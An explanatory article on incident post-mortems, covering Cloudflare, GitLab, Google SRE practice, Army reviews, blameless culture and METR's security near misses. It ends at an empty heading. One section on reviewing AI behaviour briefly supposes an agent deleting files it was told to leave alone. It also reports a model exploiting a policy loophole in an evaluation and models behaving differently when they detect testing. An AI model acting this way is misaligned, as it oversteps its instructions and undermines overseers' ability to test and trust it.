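# Post-mortems in AI labs and other technology organisations: how they are done, what they reveal and what they miss

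## What is a post-mortem?

A post-mortem is a structured written review of a failure, covering what happened, why it happened and what will change. The name comes from medicine, where it means the examination of a body after death. Software companies write post-mortems after outages, data losses and security breaches, and AI labs now also write them about their models' behaviour. Some organisations call a post-mortem an "incident review".

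A post-mortem from Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, shows what such a review contains. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the error pages that visitors began to see that day to a change that engineers had made to database permissions at 11:05 a.m. The change caused a routine query to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a configuration file for software that detects automated traffic. The network copied the file to every machine, and the software crashed because the file exceeded its limit of 200 entries.

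The team at first suspected an attack. Errors came and went because only part of the database had the new permissions, so the file sent out every five minutes was sometimes good and sometimes bad. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also failed at the same time. Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24, and all services were working again by 17:06. Prince ended the post-mortem by listing four planned repairs, including stricter checks on files that Cloudflare generates itself. On 5 December the network failed again for about 25 minutes, affecting 28% of the applications behind it, and the company announced a wider repair programme in *Code Orange* (2025).

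Most of the vocabulary of the field fits this one case.

| Term | Meaning | In the Cloudflare outage |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An unplanned event that harms, or could have harmed, a service, its users or third parties | The hours of error pages |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | None; an oversized file that engineers caught before it spread would have counted |
| Root cause | The one underlying cause that some methods seek, whose removal would have prevented the incident | The permissions change is one candidate, the query that returned duplicates another |
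| Contributing factor | Any condition that helped to make the incident possible, with no claim that it was the only one | The 200-entry limit, the unhandled error, the speed at which files spread |
| Action item | A specific change, with an owner and a deadline, that follows from a post-mortem | Prince's four repairs come close, but the published list has no owners or deadlines |

In American aviation, Mola defines an "incident" as an event other than an accident that affects or could affect safe operations. Technology companies use the word more broadly, to include disasters. Investigators disagree about whether an event like Cloudflare's has a single root cause.

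People also use "post-mortem" for three different activities. In an incident review, the people who run a service examine one event, usually soon after it. A project retrospective reviews a finished or abandoned project in the same way, but it covers months of decisions, and there may be no single moment of failure. In an accident investigation, such as one after a plane crash, the investigators belong to an outside body that the airline neither employs nor directs. The difference matters when reading a published post-mortem. Prince's account is detailed and frank, but he is the chief executive of the company whose network failed.

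### Where the practice came from

US law has provided for outside investigation of aircraft accidents since 1926, when Congress charged the Department of Commerce with investigating their causes. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, that duty passed to the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940, and in 1967 Congress set up the NTSB as an independent agency within the new Department of Transportation. A 1974 act cut the board's remaining ties to the department to avoid conflicts of interest. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, adopted its first standards for accident inquiries in 1951. Its current rules, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), make prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation and rule out apportioning blame or liability.

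The US Army has a similar practice, the after-action review, which is a guided discussion that compares what a unit planned with what happened. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) describes two older practices behind it. The first began when the military historian S. L. A. Marshall could not reconstruct the battles of the Second World War from official records, so he assembled soldiers straight after the fighting and questioned them as a group. By the end of the war his team had held more than 2,000 such interviews in Europe alone. The second practice served as a warning. After training exercises, umpires who had seen little of the action estimated who had won, partly from such things as the noise an attacking unit made, and then lectured the troops on their errors, which the troops resented.

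Better records changed this. In 1973 the Army fielded a training system that put a telescope on every rifle and a number on every helmet. A soldier who could read an opponent's number fired a blank and reported the number to a controller, who passed on word that the opponent was a casualty. In early trials of this kind of system, soldiers started meeting without being told to, to work out what had happened to them. The formal after-action review followed in the mid-1970s.

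Unlike a post-mortem, the U.S. Army's after-action review is mainly spoken, and units hold one after successes as well as failures. *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews* (Garvin, 2000) lists the four questions that every session works through: what the unit set out to do, what happened, why it happened and what to do next time. Army guidelines allot a quarter of the time to the first two questions together, a quarter to the third and half to the fourth. Garvin observed that many groups outside the Army skip straight to the causes and then argue endlessly because they never agreed on the goal or the facts. Facilitators forbid blame, and the Army keeps mistakes that soldiers admit in a session out of their personnel evaluations, but one officer told Garvin that hiding a fact could end a career. Line officers took about a decade to accept the method. It remains Army doctrine, and the U.S. Army's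 *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) announced a new guide to it.

In software, holding a retrospective on a whole project was standard advice by the 1990s, but many companies ignored it. *A Defined Process For Project Postmortem Review* (Collier, DeMarco and Fearey, 1996) cites a survey of 92 organisations by Kuldeep Kumar in which more than a fifth held no post-mortems. Of those that did, more than half reviewed fewer than half of their projects. Post-mortems were probably even rarer than these figures suggest, since 79% of the organisations Kumar approached did not take part. Collier and colleagues blamed fear of frank analysis and secrecy. Companies that might face lawsuits did not publicise how they recorded their failures, so each one had to invent the procedure again.

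Their remedy was a published procedure in five steps. The team answers a confidential survey, gathers figures on cost, schedule and defects, and holds a debriefing meeting. Then six to eight people who know the reasons for the main decisions spend four to six hours on a "Project History Day". They lay out a timeline and ask why each important event occurred, then why that cause occurred, until they have no new answers. This commonly produces 60 to 100 candidate causes, which the group cuts to about 20. The last step is an open letter to the rest of the organisation, naming the one problem that the company must fix before it starts another project. The process was meant to be "blame-free", with a named person responsible for acting on each lesson. The paper draws on first-hand experience with more than 1,300 people on some 22 projects, but does not compare them with teams that did not use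 the procedure.

The incident review in its present form owes most to John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy, who published "Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture" on the company's engineering blog in 2012. In the reposted version, Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, Allspaw argued that engineers who expect punishment will leave out the details that explain a failure, so managers will know less about how the work is really done and the failure will happen again. In a blameless review, the reviewers therefore assume that people acted reasonably on what they knew, and ask why their actions made sense to them. Allspaw took this approach from research on accidents, especially the work of Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel. In a comment under The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, he later claimed to have coined "blameless postmortem". The phrase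 may well be his, though Collier and colleagues had promised much the same thing sixteen years before his essay. The essay contained no practical instructions, but in November 2016 Etsy (2016) introduced a guide for the people who lead the meetings.

By then, Google had brought the idea to a much larger audience with its 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, named after the company's term for the engineers who keep its services running. The book's chapter *Postmortem Culture* defines a post-mortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root cause or causes, and the follow-up actions. It also advises teams to decide in advance which events require one. Typical triggers are data loss, an outage beyond a set threshold, or a failure that a person noticed before monitoring detected it.

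Google traces blameless culture to healthcare and avionics and cites Allspaw's essay. The claim about aviation is broadly consistent with ICAO's rule. Neither Google's chapter nor Allspaw's essay mentions the Army, so it is safer to regard the Army's after-action review as a related practice than as the origin of the software post-mortem.

### How an AI lab trains, tests and releases a model

AI labs' models are large neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Engineers write the training procedure but not the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such models learn from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions, and when a model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. In the first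 stage, pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Many models also write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act, but it may not fully show why a model acted.

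Before release, the lab runs evaluations, tests of what the model can do or tends to do. Many of them test it as an agent, an AI model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. Each run leaves a transcript, the record of its inputs, actions, outputs and any written reasoning the lab keeps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but only the reservation database shows whether it did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one such release. The company saved versions of the model during training, tested the final ones for dangerous knowledge and reckless behaviour, and brought in outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute. It then released the same weights in two forms. Fable 5 was generally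 available, with extra safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners without some of those safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 records the same arrangement for the next version.

### Why a model's behaviour is a new kind of object for review

Many failures at AI labs are ordinary software failures, and an ordinary post-mortem suits them. A trained model's behaviour is harder to explain because nobody wrote it as code. Prince could print the faulty query and point out that it lacked a condition specifying which database to read. If an agent deletes files after being told to leave them alone, there is no faulty line to find. The behaviour comes from the model's weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood. The lab can retrain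 the model, reword its instructions or block the action, and any of these may work without anyone learning what caused the behaviour.

A blameless review also loses its best source of evidence when the actor was a model rather than an engineer. Allspaw's method depends on asking an engineer what she saw, expected and assumed at the time. A model can answer the same questions, but its answers are more output from the system under investigation. Its chain of thought helps only partly. Anthropic found that the reasoning text of Mythos 5 was denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, and that it did not always show when the model was aware of being tested.

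Even the Army's first question, what the unit set out to do, can be hard to answer. In one evaluation, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, found a loophole in the policy while handling a flight booking. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic judged its solution better for the user.

The same input can also give different outputs by chance, because a language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and the software normally draws from them at random. When an agent works through a task, a small difference at an early step can change all the later ones. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row.

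The same arithmetic applies to replaying a failure to study it. If a model misbehaves in one run in 1,000, the chance that 300 replays will show no misbehaviour is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. An investigator would need roughly 3,000 runs without misbehaviour to be 95% confident that a repair had brought the rate below one in 1,000. Ordinary software can be erratic too, as Cloudflare's was, but Cloudflare's engineers traced the variation to which part of the database had produced the latest file.

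The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a model may also behave differently in a replay than it did in the incident. The product may have changed too. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 11 June it had changed how one of the safeguards worked and rewritten the description. Unless the lab has kept the earlier configuration, an investigator who starts a week after an incident may be unable to run the system that failed.

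## How is a post-mortem carried out?

The process starts with the triggers that a team has fixed in advance. Google's full list has five:

- downtime or degraded service that users can see, beyond a set threshold
- any loss of data
- an intervention by the engineer on call, such as undoing a release or rerouting traffic
- a recovery that takes longer than a set time
- a failure of monitoring, which usually means that a person had to find the problem

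Anyone with a stake in an event can also ask for a post-mortem. Teams use thresholds because post-mortems take time to write, and setting them in advance means a tired team doesn't have to argue about whether an outage was bad enough to need one. An event that required an engineer to intervene counts even if users lost nothing, so the list includes some near misses.

The next job is to preserve the evidence, which disappears quickly as engineers restart machines, systems delete old logs and people forget what they were thinking. At Google, the people handling an outage keep a shared document as they work, so much of the record already exists when service returns. Google's *Example Incident State Document* lists the current status, the person in charge and the conditions for declaring the incident over. When someone starts writing the post-mortem, Google's software copies the chat logs, the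 timeline and the list of who held which role into the draft.

### A worked example: the Shakespeare Search outage

Google's *Example Postmortem* covers a fictional 66-minute outage of a search engine for Shakespeare's works. Someone discovers a new sonnet containing a word that Shakespeare used nowhere else, and many people search for that word. Because of a bug, each search for a word missing from the index uses up a file descriptor, the operating system's handle for an open file or connection, and never releases it. A program can hold only a limited number of file descriptors, so the search programs run out and crash.

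| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:51 | News breaks of the new sonnet |
| 14:53 | Traffic rises 88-fold after a post on an online forum |
| 14:54 | The outage begins |
| 14:55 | Alerts reach the engineer on call |
| 15:01 | The engineer declares an incident and puts a colleague in command |
| 15:04 | Another engineer, who happened to see an email about the sonnet, finds its text |
| 15:18 | A developer finds the leak in the logs and confirms it in the code |
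| 15:23 | The team sends all traffic to one cluster of servers, sacrificing it so that the others can recover and grow |
| 15:33 | Traffic returns to the other clusters, which start failing again |
| 15:34 | The team finds an order-of-magnitude error in its sums for the extra capacity |
| 15:36 | An updated index, with the sonnet in it, reaches every cluster and the worst is over |
| 16:00 | The outage ends |
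| 16:30 | The incident ends after 30 minutes of normal service |

The rest of the document depends on the timeline. It shows how long each stage took: one minute to the first alert, 24 minutes to find the bug and 42 minutes to bring users relief. It also records the wrong turns, which people tend to leave out when they describe an incident from memory. The example starts three minutes before the outage, which follows the advice in *The Blameless Postmortem*, a guide from PagerDuty, a company that sells alerting software. Working forward from a point before the failure, rather than backward from the repair, helps to limit hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was.

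The impact section records an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries and no lost revenue, which helps readers judge how much effort a repair deserves. Google wants an estimate even when the data are poor, because a team must be able to measure a problem to know whether it has fixed it.

The example separates the trigger, which was the surge in traffic, from the root causes. These were the very high load combined with the leak, which crashed too few programs under normal traffic for anyone to notice. The distinction helps investigators choose repairs, since Google can fix the leak but cannot control public interest in Shakespeare. To get from the trigger to the root causes, Google suggests techniques such as the "five whys", in which investigators keep asking why each cause occurred.

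A section on lessons covers what went well, what went wrong and "where we got lucky". The last heading is for near misses within the incident. In this case, a mailing list of Shakespeare enthusiasts happened to have a copy of the sonnet, and the engineers could not have updated the index so soon without it. One action item is to look into running the indexing continuously, which might make the team less dependent on such luck.

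The timeline gives the mistake in the capacity calculation one line and doesn't name who made it. Neither the lessons nor the action items mention the mistake, although a new set of instructions for this type of failure may be meant to cover it. A reviewer could fairly ask why engineers were calculating server capacity on a whiteboard during an outage.

### Interviews, drafting and review

Logs record what people did but rarely what they believed at the time, so someone has to ask them. PagerDuty recommends questions that begin with "what" and "how", such as "What did you think was happening?", and advises against "why" because it pushes people to justify themselves. Interviewers should also ask what might lead any responder to take a given step, which keeps the focus on the situation rather than the person's character. The Army's reviews and Collier's "History Day" ask why, but mainly about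 events. PagerDuty also suggests inviting someone from another team to ask whatever comes to mind, because outsiders notice things that the team has stopped questioning.

Google wants one person to own the draft and everyone who took part in the incident to collaborate on it. The Shakespeare example falls short of this, because its three authors include neither the engineer on call nor the developer who found the bug.

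Google shows what else can go wrong by publishing a bad and a good post-mortem of the same real outage. Engineers were retiring one rack of servers, and the automated process failed after erasing the disks, so they ran it again. This time the program searched for machines still active in the rack, found none and passed on an empty list. Another program had a bug that made it treat an empty list as "no filter", so within minutes it erased every machine of that type worldwide. Google had enough spare capacity elsewhere that users saw only slightly slower service during the two days it took to reinstall the machines.

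The bad version came out four months later. Its background and glossary sections were blank, and the only number in it was the length of the outage. It blamed one engineer alone and included the phrase "careless ignorance". One of its action items was to make humans less error-prone. The good version circulated within a week, while memories were fresh. It explained the technical terms, gave traffic figures and linked each conclusion to its data.

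A group of senior engineers then reads the draft. Google says that "an unreviewed postmortem might as well never have existed", and suggests that the reviewers check whether the team collected the key data, assessed the impact fully, went deep enough into the causes, gave the repairs the right priority and told the people who needed to know. Any remaining comments are settled in regular review meetings.

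### Action items and follow-up

The Shakespeare post-mortem ends with nine action items, each with a named owner. Six are meant to prevent a repeat, including fixing the leak and making the service reject excess traffic. One is meant to reduce the harm from the next failure, and another schedules a practice drill. The ninth halts new releases for about a month because the outage used up the service's "error budget", the amount of unreliability Google allows it in a given period. Three of the nine were finished when the post-mortem was published.

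In its later guidance, Google says every action item should have an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a verifiable end state, such as an alert that fires when more than a given percentage of machines disappears. In the Shakespeare example, four items have no tracking number, none has a priority and only the release freeze has a date. Google also warns in the example that the first fixes people suggest after an outage are often too extreme, too costly or too narrowly aimed at the last failure.

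The finished document goes to everyone who could learn from it, with any details that might identify a user removed. Google keeps thousands of post-mortems, going back to 2009, in a searchable store open to all employees. It files the action items in the same system as other software bugs so that managers can see which remain open. Staff discuss old post-mortems in reading clubs, and new engineers act them out in an exercise called the "Wheel of Misfortune", with the original incident commander in the room. Google warns that rewarding engineers for writing post-mortems but not for closing the action items leads to few repairs.

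Three years after the disk erasure, a similar failure hit the same type of machine. Google reports that the earlier repairs made the second incident far smaller. This is a single example chosen by Google, but it shows what a post-mortem is supposed to achieve.

### The blameless rule

Allspaw argued for blameless reviews on the grounds that people who fear punishment leave things out. Google adds a second reason, that a company can fix the systems around people but not the people themselves.

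In the disk erasure, for example, the danger lay in software that treated "no machines" as "all machines", and reprimanding an engineer would not have fixed it. A review that looked for a culprit would find the engineer who ran the process a second time and might stop there, even though retrying a failed job is normal and the next engineer would probably have done the same.

Sidney Dekker, the accident researcher whose work Allspaw drew on, describes an old and a new view of human error. In the old view, mistakes cause failures, so an organisation becomes safer by removing its "bad apples", while in the new view a mistake is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system.

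Blameless post-mortems can still include names. Google acknowledges that they are hard to write because the format identifies the actions that led to the incident. The company tries to offset this with public praise. At an all-hands meeting in 2014, an engineer described how a release he had pushed took down a critical service and how he reversed it within four minutes. He received two cash bonuses from colleagues and applause from an audience that included Google's founders.

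### Edmondson's hospital study

The best-known evidence that fear suppresses reports comes from nursing. In 1996 the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson published a study of drug errors in eight units chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors but found that they had more, according to Psych Safety's summary, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*.

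Trained investigators counted errors for six months by reading patients' charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. The rate ran from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, a tenfold range. Edmondson separately sent a survey about leadership and teamwork to 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists, and 159 replied. Across the eight units, the error rate had a correlation of 0.74 with how well the nurse manager coached staff and 0.76 with how well members thought their unit performed. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.)

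Edmondson's explanation was that staff in open units hid fewer errors, so the investigators could count more of them. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reveals 30% of them, while another makes 10 and reveals 90%. The first records six errors and the second nine, so the unit that makes half as many errors looks worse.

Two further findings support her. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that the investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but 0.31, too weak to be statistically significant, for errors that chart review also found. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, observed all eight units and ranked them on openness. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. Harvard Magazine reported that a nurse in one of the punitive units recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

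The study covered only eight units and could not measure undetected errors. Its survey measure of willingness to report errors had a correlation of only 0.55 with the error rate, which was not significant. Psych Safety stresses that Edmondson did not claim to have shown that open units make fewer actual errors. According to CIO Insight's *Forgive and Remember*, the physicians behind the wider project nonetheless stopped treating reported errors as objective data.

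Later research is mixed. Lee and Dahinten (2021), in *Psychological Safety as a Mediator*, surveyed 526 nurses in South Korea and linked inclusive managers to speaking up and reporting errors, partly because nurses felt safer. But *The Influence of Nursing Leadership Styles on Medication Safety*, a review, includes a study of 144 American nurses in which an inspiring style of leadership had no significant overall effect on willingness to report. Another review, *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, found that four of six studies linked positive safety attitudes with fewer medication errors. A good climate may well both reduce errors and lead staff to report more of those that occur, in which case the recorded number could rise or fall.

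Technology companies have the same problem when they judge a team by its number of incidents. Great Circle's *The incident metrics mirage* (2026) adds that a company gaining users, features and new engineers every month should expect more incidents anyway.

### How METR reviewed two near misses

Near misses are easier to hide than outages because nobody outside the organisation has noticed them. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, chose to publish two of its own. Both were security events from earlier that year, and as far as METR could tell, the attackers reached no sensitive information in either (METR, 2026).

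In March, attackers stole a key that lets software use an AI company's models from a cloud server that a METR researcher had set up personally. The researcher had put the server behind a login, but a fault in the AI-written application silently disabled the login. Over three weeks, the attackers used up about $600,000 worth of credits that the company had given METR.

METR's review covers why nobody noticed the theft in as much depth as the theft itself. Staff were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages because they run large evaluations on unreleased models. The internal dashboard did not show all users the requests that the developer's system had rejected for exceeding a limit. METR was also not paying for the usage, so it had no bill that could have revealed the theft and no way to cap spending on the key.

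METR stopped the server and took an image of it, a complete copy that investigators can study later. It also imaged the researcher's laptop before wiping it. An outside security consultancy, Calif, checked METR's findings and made its own assessment. METR then tightened its rules on keeping credentials on personal machines, introduced a security review for applications that researchers put online, and added spending alerts where it could.

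This event was only partly a near miss. METR's sensitive data was unharmed, but someone used up $600,000 of credits, so the theft was also an incident by the usual definition.

In May, after a tip-off that attackers were targeting it, METR shut down nearly all its public services while it worked out the scope of the attack. Around the same time, it had accidentally exposed a tool for querying its database, and a bug in the tool could have revealed unpublished evaluation data. The database was not supposed to hold anything sensitive, but some sensitive material had been added by mistake. An independent researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the tool offline and paid a reward.

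The attackers had briefly tried the tool, and METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. According to a footnote, METR took the tool down in the first days of the attack and then put it back without noticing the bug. The attackers did not try it again. That detail belongs under Google's heading "where we got lucky". A near-miss review most needs to find details like this, because they show how close the event came to causing real harm. METR has since separated its public systems from its internal ones, so that a mistake in the public systems cannot expose the internal ones.

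METR let several of the AI companies it works with read the account before publication and made what it calls minor wording changes in response.

### Objections to blamelessness

METR does not name the researcher whose server leaked the key, but it revoked all of the researcher's access at once, possibly just to contain the leak. It does not explain why the researcher was using a personal server. The lesson is about METR if official servers were slow to obtain, but partly about the researcher if they ignored a clear rule.

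Blameless reviews assume that everyone involved meant well and acted reasonably. Critics worry that a review that starts from this assumption could miss cases where it is false. In hospitals, for example, staff sometimes disregard safety rules they know, and whole units can come to treat the violations as normal.

Dekker proposes a "just culture", which does not promise immunity. He argues that the facts alone do not settle whether something was an honest mistake or negligence. Someone has to decide after the event, usually knowing how badly things turned out, so an organisation should settle who has the authority to do so. He also sees accountability as giving a full account and helping with the repair, which a frightened employee is less likely to do. On this view, a company can deal with suspected recklessness through a separate disciplinary process and keep the post-mortem for finding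 out what happened. An engineer who knows about the disciplinary process may still keep quiet, so the separation is never complete. Where a whole unit has been breaking a rule, punishing only the person whose violation happened to cause an incident would change little.

Blamelessness can also protect managers. If reviewers conclude that "the process" allowed a risky release, whoever set the deadline never has to explain it. The new view of error does not require shielding managers in this way, because it treats their decisions as part of the system. When the same failure keeps returning, Google tells reviewers to ask whether new features are crowding out repairs and whether the service is overdue for redesign, which are both questions about managers' choices. Junior staff may still be unwilling to put these questions to their own boss, and rules about wording cannot ensure that they will.

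PagerDuty reports that J. Paul Reed considers the blameless post-mortem a myth. Reed argues that people blame by instinct, and that a team that declares itself blameless has only stopped noticing that it does so. Reed prefers "blame-aware" reviews, in which participants expect the impulse to blame, point it out and then keep looking for causes. PagerDuty repeats the claim that evolution hardwired this impulse but offers no evidence for it. The practical advice does not depend on that claim. If a question makes someone defensive, the person leading the meeting should explain what it was meant to find out and what it was not meant to imply.

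The remaining complaint is that teams treat post-mortems as a ritual and fill in the template because the rules require it. According to Google, the symptoms include engineers who are relieved not to be involved, overloaded teams that leave action items incomplete, and incidents that closely resemble earlier ones.

### Post-mortems drafted by AI

AI has made post-mortems much less work to carry out. In *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026) walk through a simulated outage. At the end, an engineer types one command, and an AI tool gathers the conversations, metrics and logs, builds the timeline, writes a post-mortem on Google's standard template and suggests action items. It can also file those items and assign them to owners. Malesevic and Heiser, in *AI in SRE*, describe AI agents that draft post-mortems as part of Google's incident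 management. Automation is most clearly useful for the timeline. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, explain that the record of what responders did is scattered across chat messages, notes and typed commands, and that rebuilding it by hand is slow and often leaves gaps. Their system also extracts the explanations that engineers considered during the incident.

In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (Surfing Complexity, 2026), Lorin Hochstein accepts that AI can usefully collect the material for a post-mortem but objects to letting it write the report. Writing forces people to check whether their explanation fits the evidence. A model can produce a plausible account that invents a connection between two systems or misses a real one, and a team that wanted to save effort is unlikely to check it closely. There is also no way to test a post-mortem as one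 tests code, by running it and seeing whether it fails. Hochstein expects, too, that the model will not talk to the people who were there.

There is some evidence for this worry. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025), which drew on 18 security analysts at Google, found that AI summaries of security incidents left out critical details in 35% of cases and introduced factual errors in 42%. It also found that when analysts worked with the AI, the summaries took less effort and were easier to read. Models have improved much since then, so error rates may be lower now, but Hochstein's point about who does the thinking would still apply. Errors also matter more when a company reuses the results. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas recommend feeding finished post-mortems back to the AI to help with later outages, which would also feed back any errors that nobody caught.

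The basic procedure has changed less than the tools. Google has rewritten its book on reliability, but the web page for the new edition, *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, still sends readers to the original chapter on post-mortems. In the new edition, Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) do question how much a well-run post-mortem can find. They recall a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them. The post-mortem was thorough and clearly explained the underlying problems and the sequence of events. They nevertheless use the case to argue for safety engineering, which tries to anticipate failures in a system as a whole, because a major outage can happen without any single component failing.

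## How do investigators move from events to causes?

A timeline shows the order of events, but an investigator still has to decide which events and conditions caused the failure. The simplest method is to keep asking why. Other methods analyse the failure as a logical tree, as a series of defences that all failed, or as a breakdown in control. Investigators using different methods can find different causes and recommend different repairs. GitLab's loss of customer data on 31 January 2017 is a good case for comparing the methods, because the company published enough detail for readers to try several.

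### How GitLab lost its data

GitLab runs GitLab.com, a website where programmers store and discuss code. In 2017 the site kept its user accounts, comments and project details in one main database, the primary. Another machine, the secondary, held a constantly updated copy that could take over if the primary failed.

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) starts at about 17:20 UTC, when an engineer copied the live database to a test system for an unrelated experiment. Around 19:00 the load on the database rose, and staff, who suspected spam, spent several hours getting it under control. They later learned that a background job had added to the load by trying to delete a GitLab employee's account and all its data. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and the account was mistakenly listed for removal.

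By about 23:00 the secondary had fallen too far behind to catch up, because the primary had already discarded parts of its running log of changes that the secondary still needed to copy. The engineers had to empty the secondary and copy everything across again. One of them emptied it, but the copying tool then hung without explanation. It was waiting for the primary to start sending data, which is normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the official documentation made this clear, and the colleague who knew was not around.

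At about 23:30 an engineer guessed that leftover files were blocking the copy and deleted the data directory again, this time on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two. By then only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained, according to GitLab's first account (2017).

GitLab had no usable daily backup, because the program that was supposed to make one was too old for the database and stopped with an error each time. The program sent warnings by email, but the mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab had also never turned on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers. The best remaining copy was the one the engineer had made six hours earlier for the experiment. It was on slow, cheap disks, so copying it back took about 18 hours. GitLab permanently lost around six hours of changes, affecting an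 estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

### Five whys

Google suggests finding root causes with the five whys, a method of repeated questioning that comes from Toyota. Wikipedia's *Five whys* says that Taiichi Ohno described it there, while Atlassian's *In defense of 5 whys* traces it to the founder, Sakichi Toyoda, in the 1930s. Five questions is usual, but investigators often ask more or fewer.

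GitLab used the method on two separate problems, the outage and the slow recovery. Its answers for the outage were roughly these:

1. The site went down because an engineer deleted the primary's data instead of the secondary's.
2. The engineer was deleting data because replication had stopped and someone had to rebuild the secondary by hand.
3. Replication had stopped because of a spike in load.
4. The load had risen because of spam and the job that was removing an employee's account.
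5. The job was running because a troll had reported the employee, and GitLab's system for handling such reports made it easy to overlook the details.

Taken literally, this chain of answers makes a troll's complaint the root cause of the outage. There is a gap between the first two answers, because rebuilding the secondary explains why someone was deleting a directory but not why they deleted the wrong one. GitLab's list of repairs nevertheless includes making the command prompts of different machines easier to tell apart. The chain also omits fatigue. InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) counted it among the causes, and the deletion came more than four hours after the load first rose.

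GitLab asked eight questions about the slow recovery and ended by finding that nobody was responsible for testing the backups. The questions followed several branches of causes, though GitLab wrote them as a single list. After following the failed backup as far as the rejected emails, for example, it went back to ask why the disk snapshots were off.

### Fault trees

A fault tree records multiple branches of possible causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to study the launch system of the Minuteman missile. The investigator writes the failure at the top and asks what would be enough to produce it. An AND gate joins events that must happen together to produce the failure, and an OR gate joins events that would each be enough alone. The investigator repeats this for each event until further breakdown would not be useful, then looks for the minimal cut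 sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that would cause the failure.

For GitLab, the event at the top could be the permanent loss of several hours of data. Three conditions had to hold at once:

- the primary's data was gone
- the secondary held no usable copy
- no recent backup existed, which in turn required that there was no archive of the change log, no recent disk snapshot and no fresh backup file

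If the events under an AND gate are independent, their probabilities multiply. For an OR gate with two independent events of probability *p* and *q*, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If GitLab's three conditions were independent and each held on 1% of days, the chance of losing data on a given day would be 0.01³, or one in a million.

But the conditions were not independent, because the engineers had emptied the secondary during the same repair in which one of them deleted the primary's data. If a deletion like this happens only while the secondary is empty, the chance rises to 0.01 × 1 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The figures are invented, but they show how much a calculation that treats backups as independent can underestimate the risk when failures share a cause.

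The tree also brings out a cause missing from both of GitLab's chains. The company was not archiving the database's change log. With an archive, the secondary could probably have caught up without a full rebuild, and GitLab could have restored the database to a moment shortly before the deletion. The missing archive therefore contributed to both the accident and the data loss. GitLab did list continuous archiving as something to investigate.

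Fault trees work best for events that either happened or did not. They are less suited to mistaken beliefs, such as an engineer's belief about which machine he or she is using.

### Reason's layered defences

The British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when holes in every slice line up. He distinguished active failures, errors by the people operating the system, from latent conditions, weaknesses that can go unnoticed for years. To use the model, an investigator lists the defences that should have stopped the accident, finds the hole in each one and asks why the organisation had left it there.

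At GitLab the mistaken deletion was the active failure. The latent conditions included the outdated backup program, the rejected emails and the lack of regular restore tests. Investigators who use the model focus on these older weaknesses rather than on the engineer, and look for ways to close the holes or add another layer.

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, was less confident about adding layers. His *How Complex Systems Fail* starts from a similar picture, in which every complex system contains many small flaws and the mixture keeps changing. The same combination is therefore unlikely to occur twice, so a repair aimed at the last step of an accident does little good. It may even do harm, because new defences complicate the system and create more places for flaws. For example, GitLab's email rules, which were meant to stop forged messages, blocked the warning that the backups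 had failed.

The Swiss cheese model can also mislead by making defences look separate. GitLab's secondary database was one of its defences, but the engineers had to remove it to repair it.

### Leveson's STAMP and CAST

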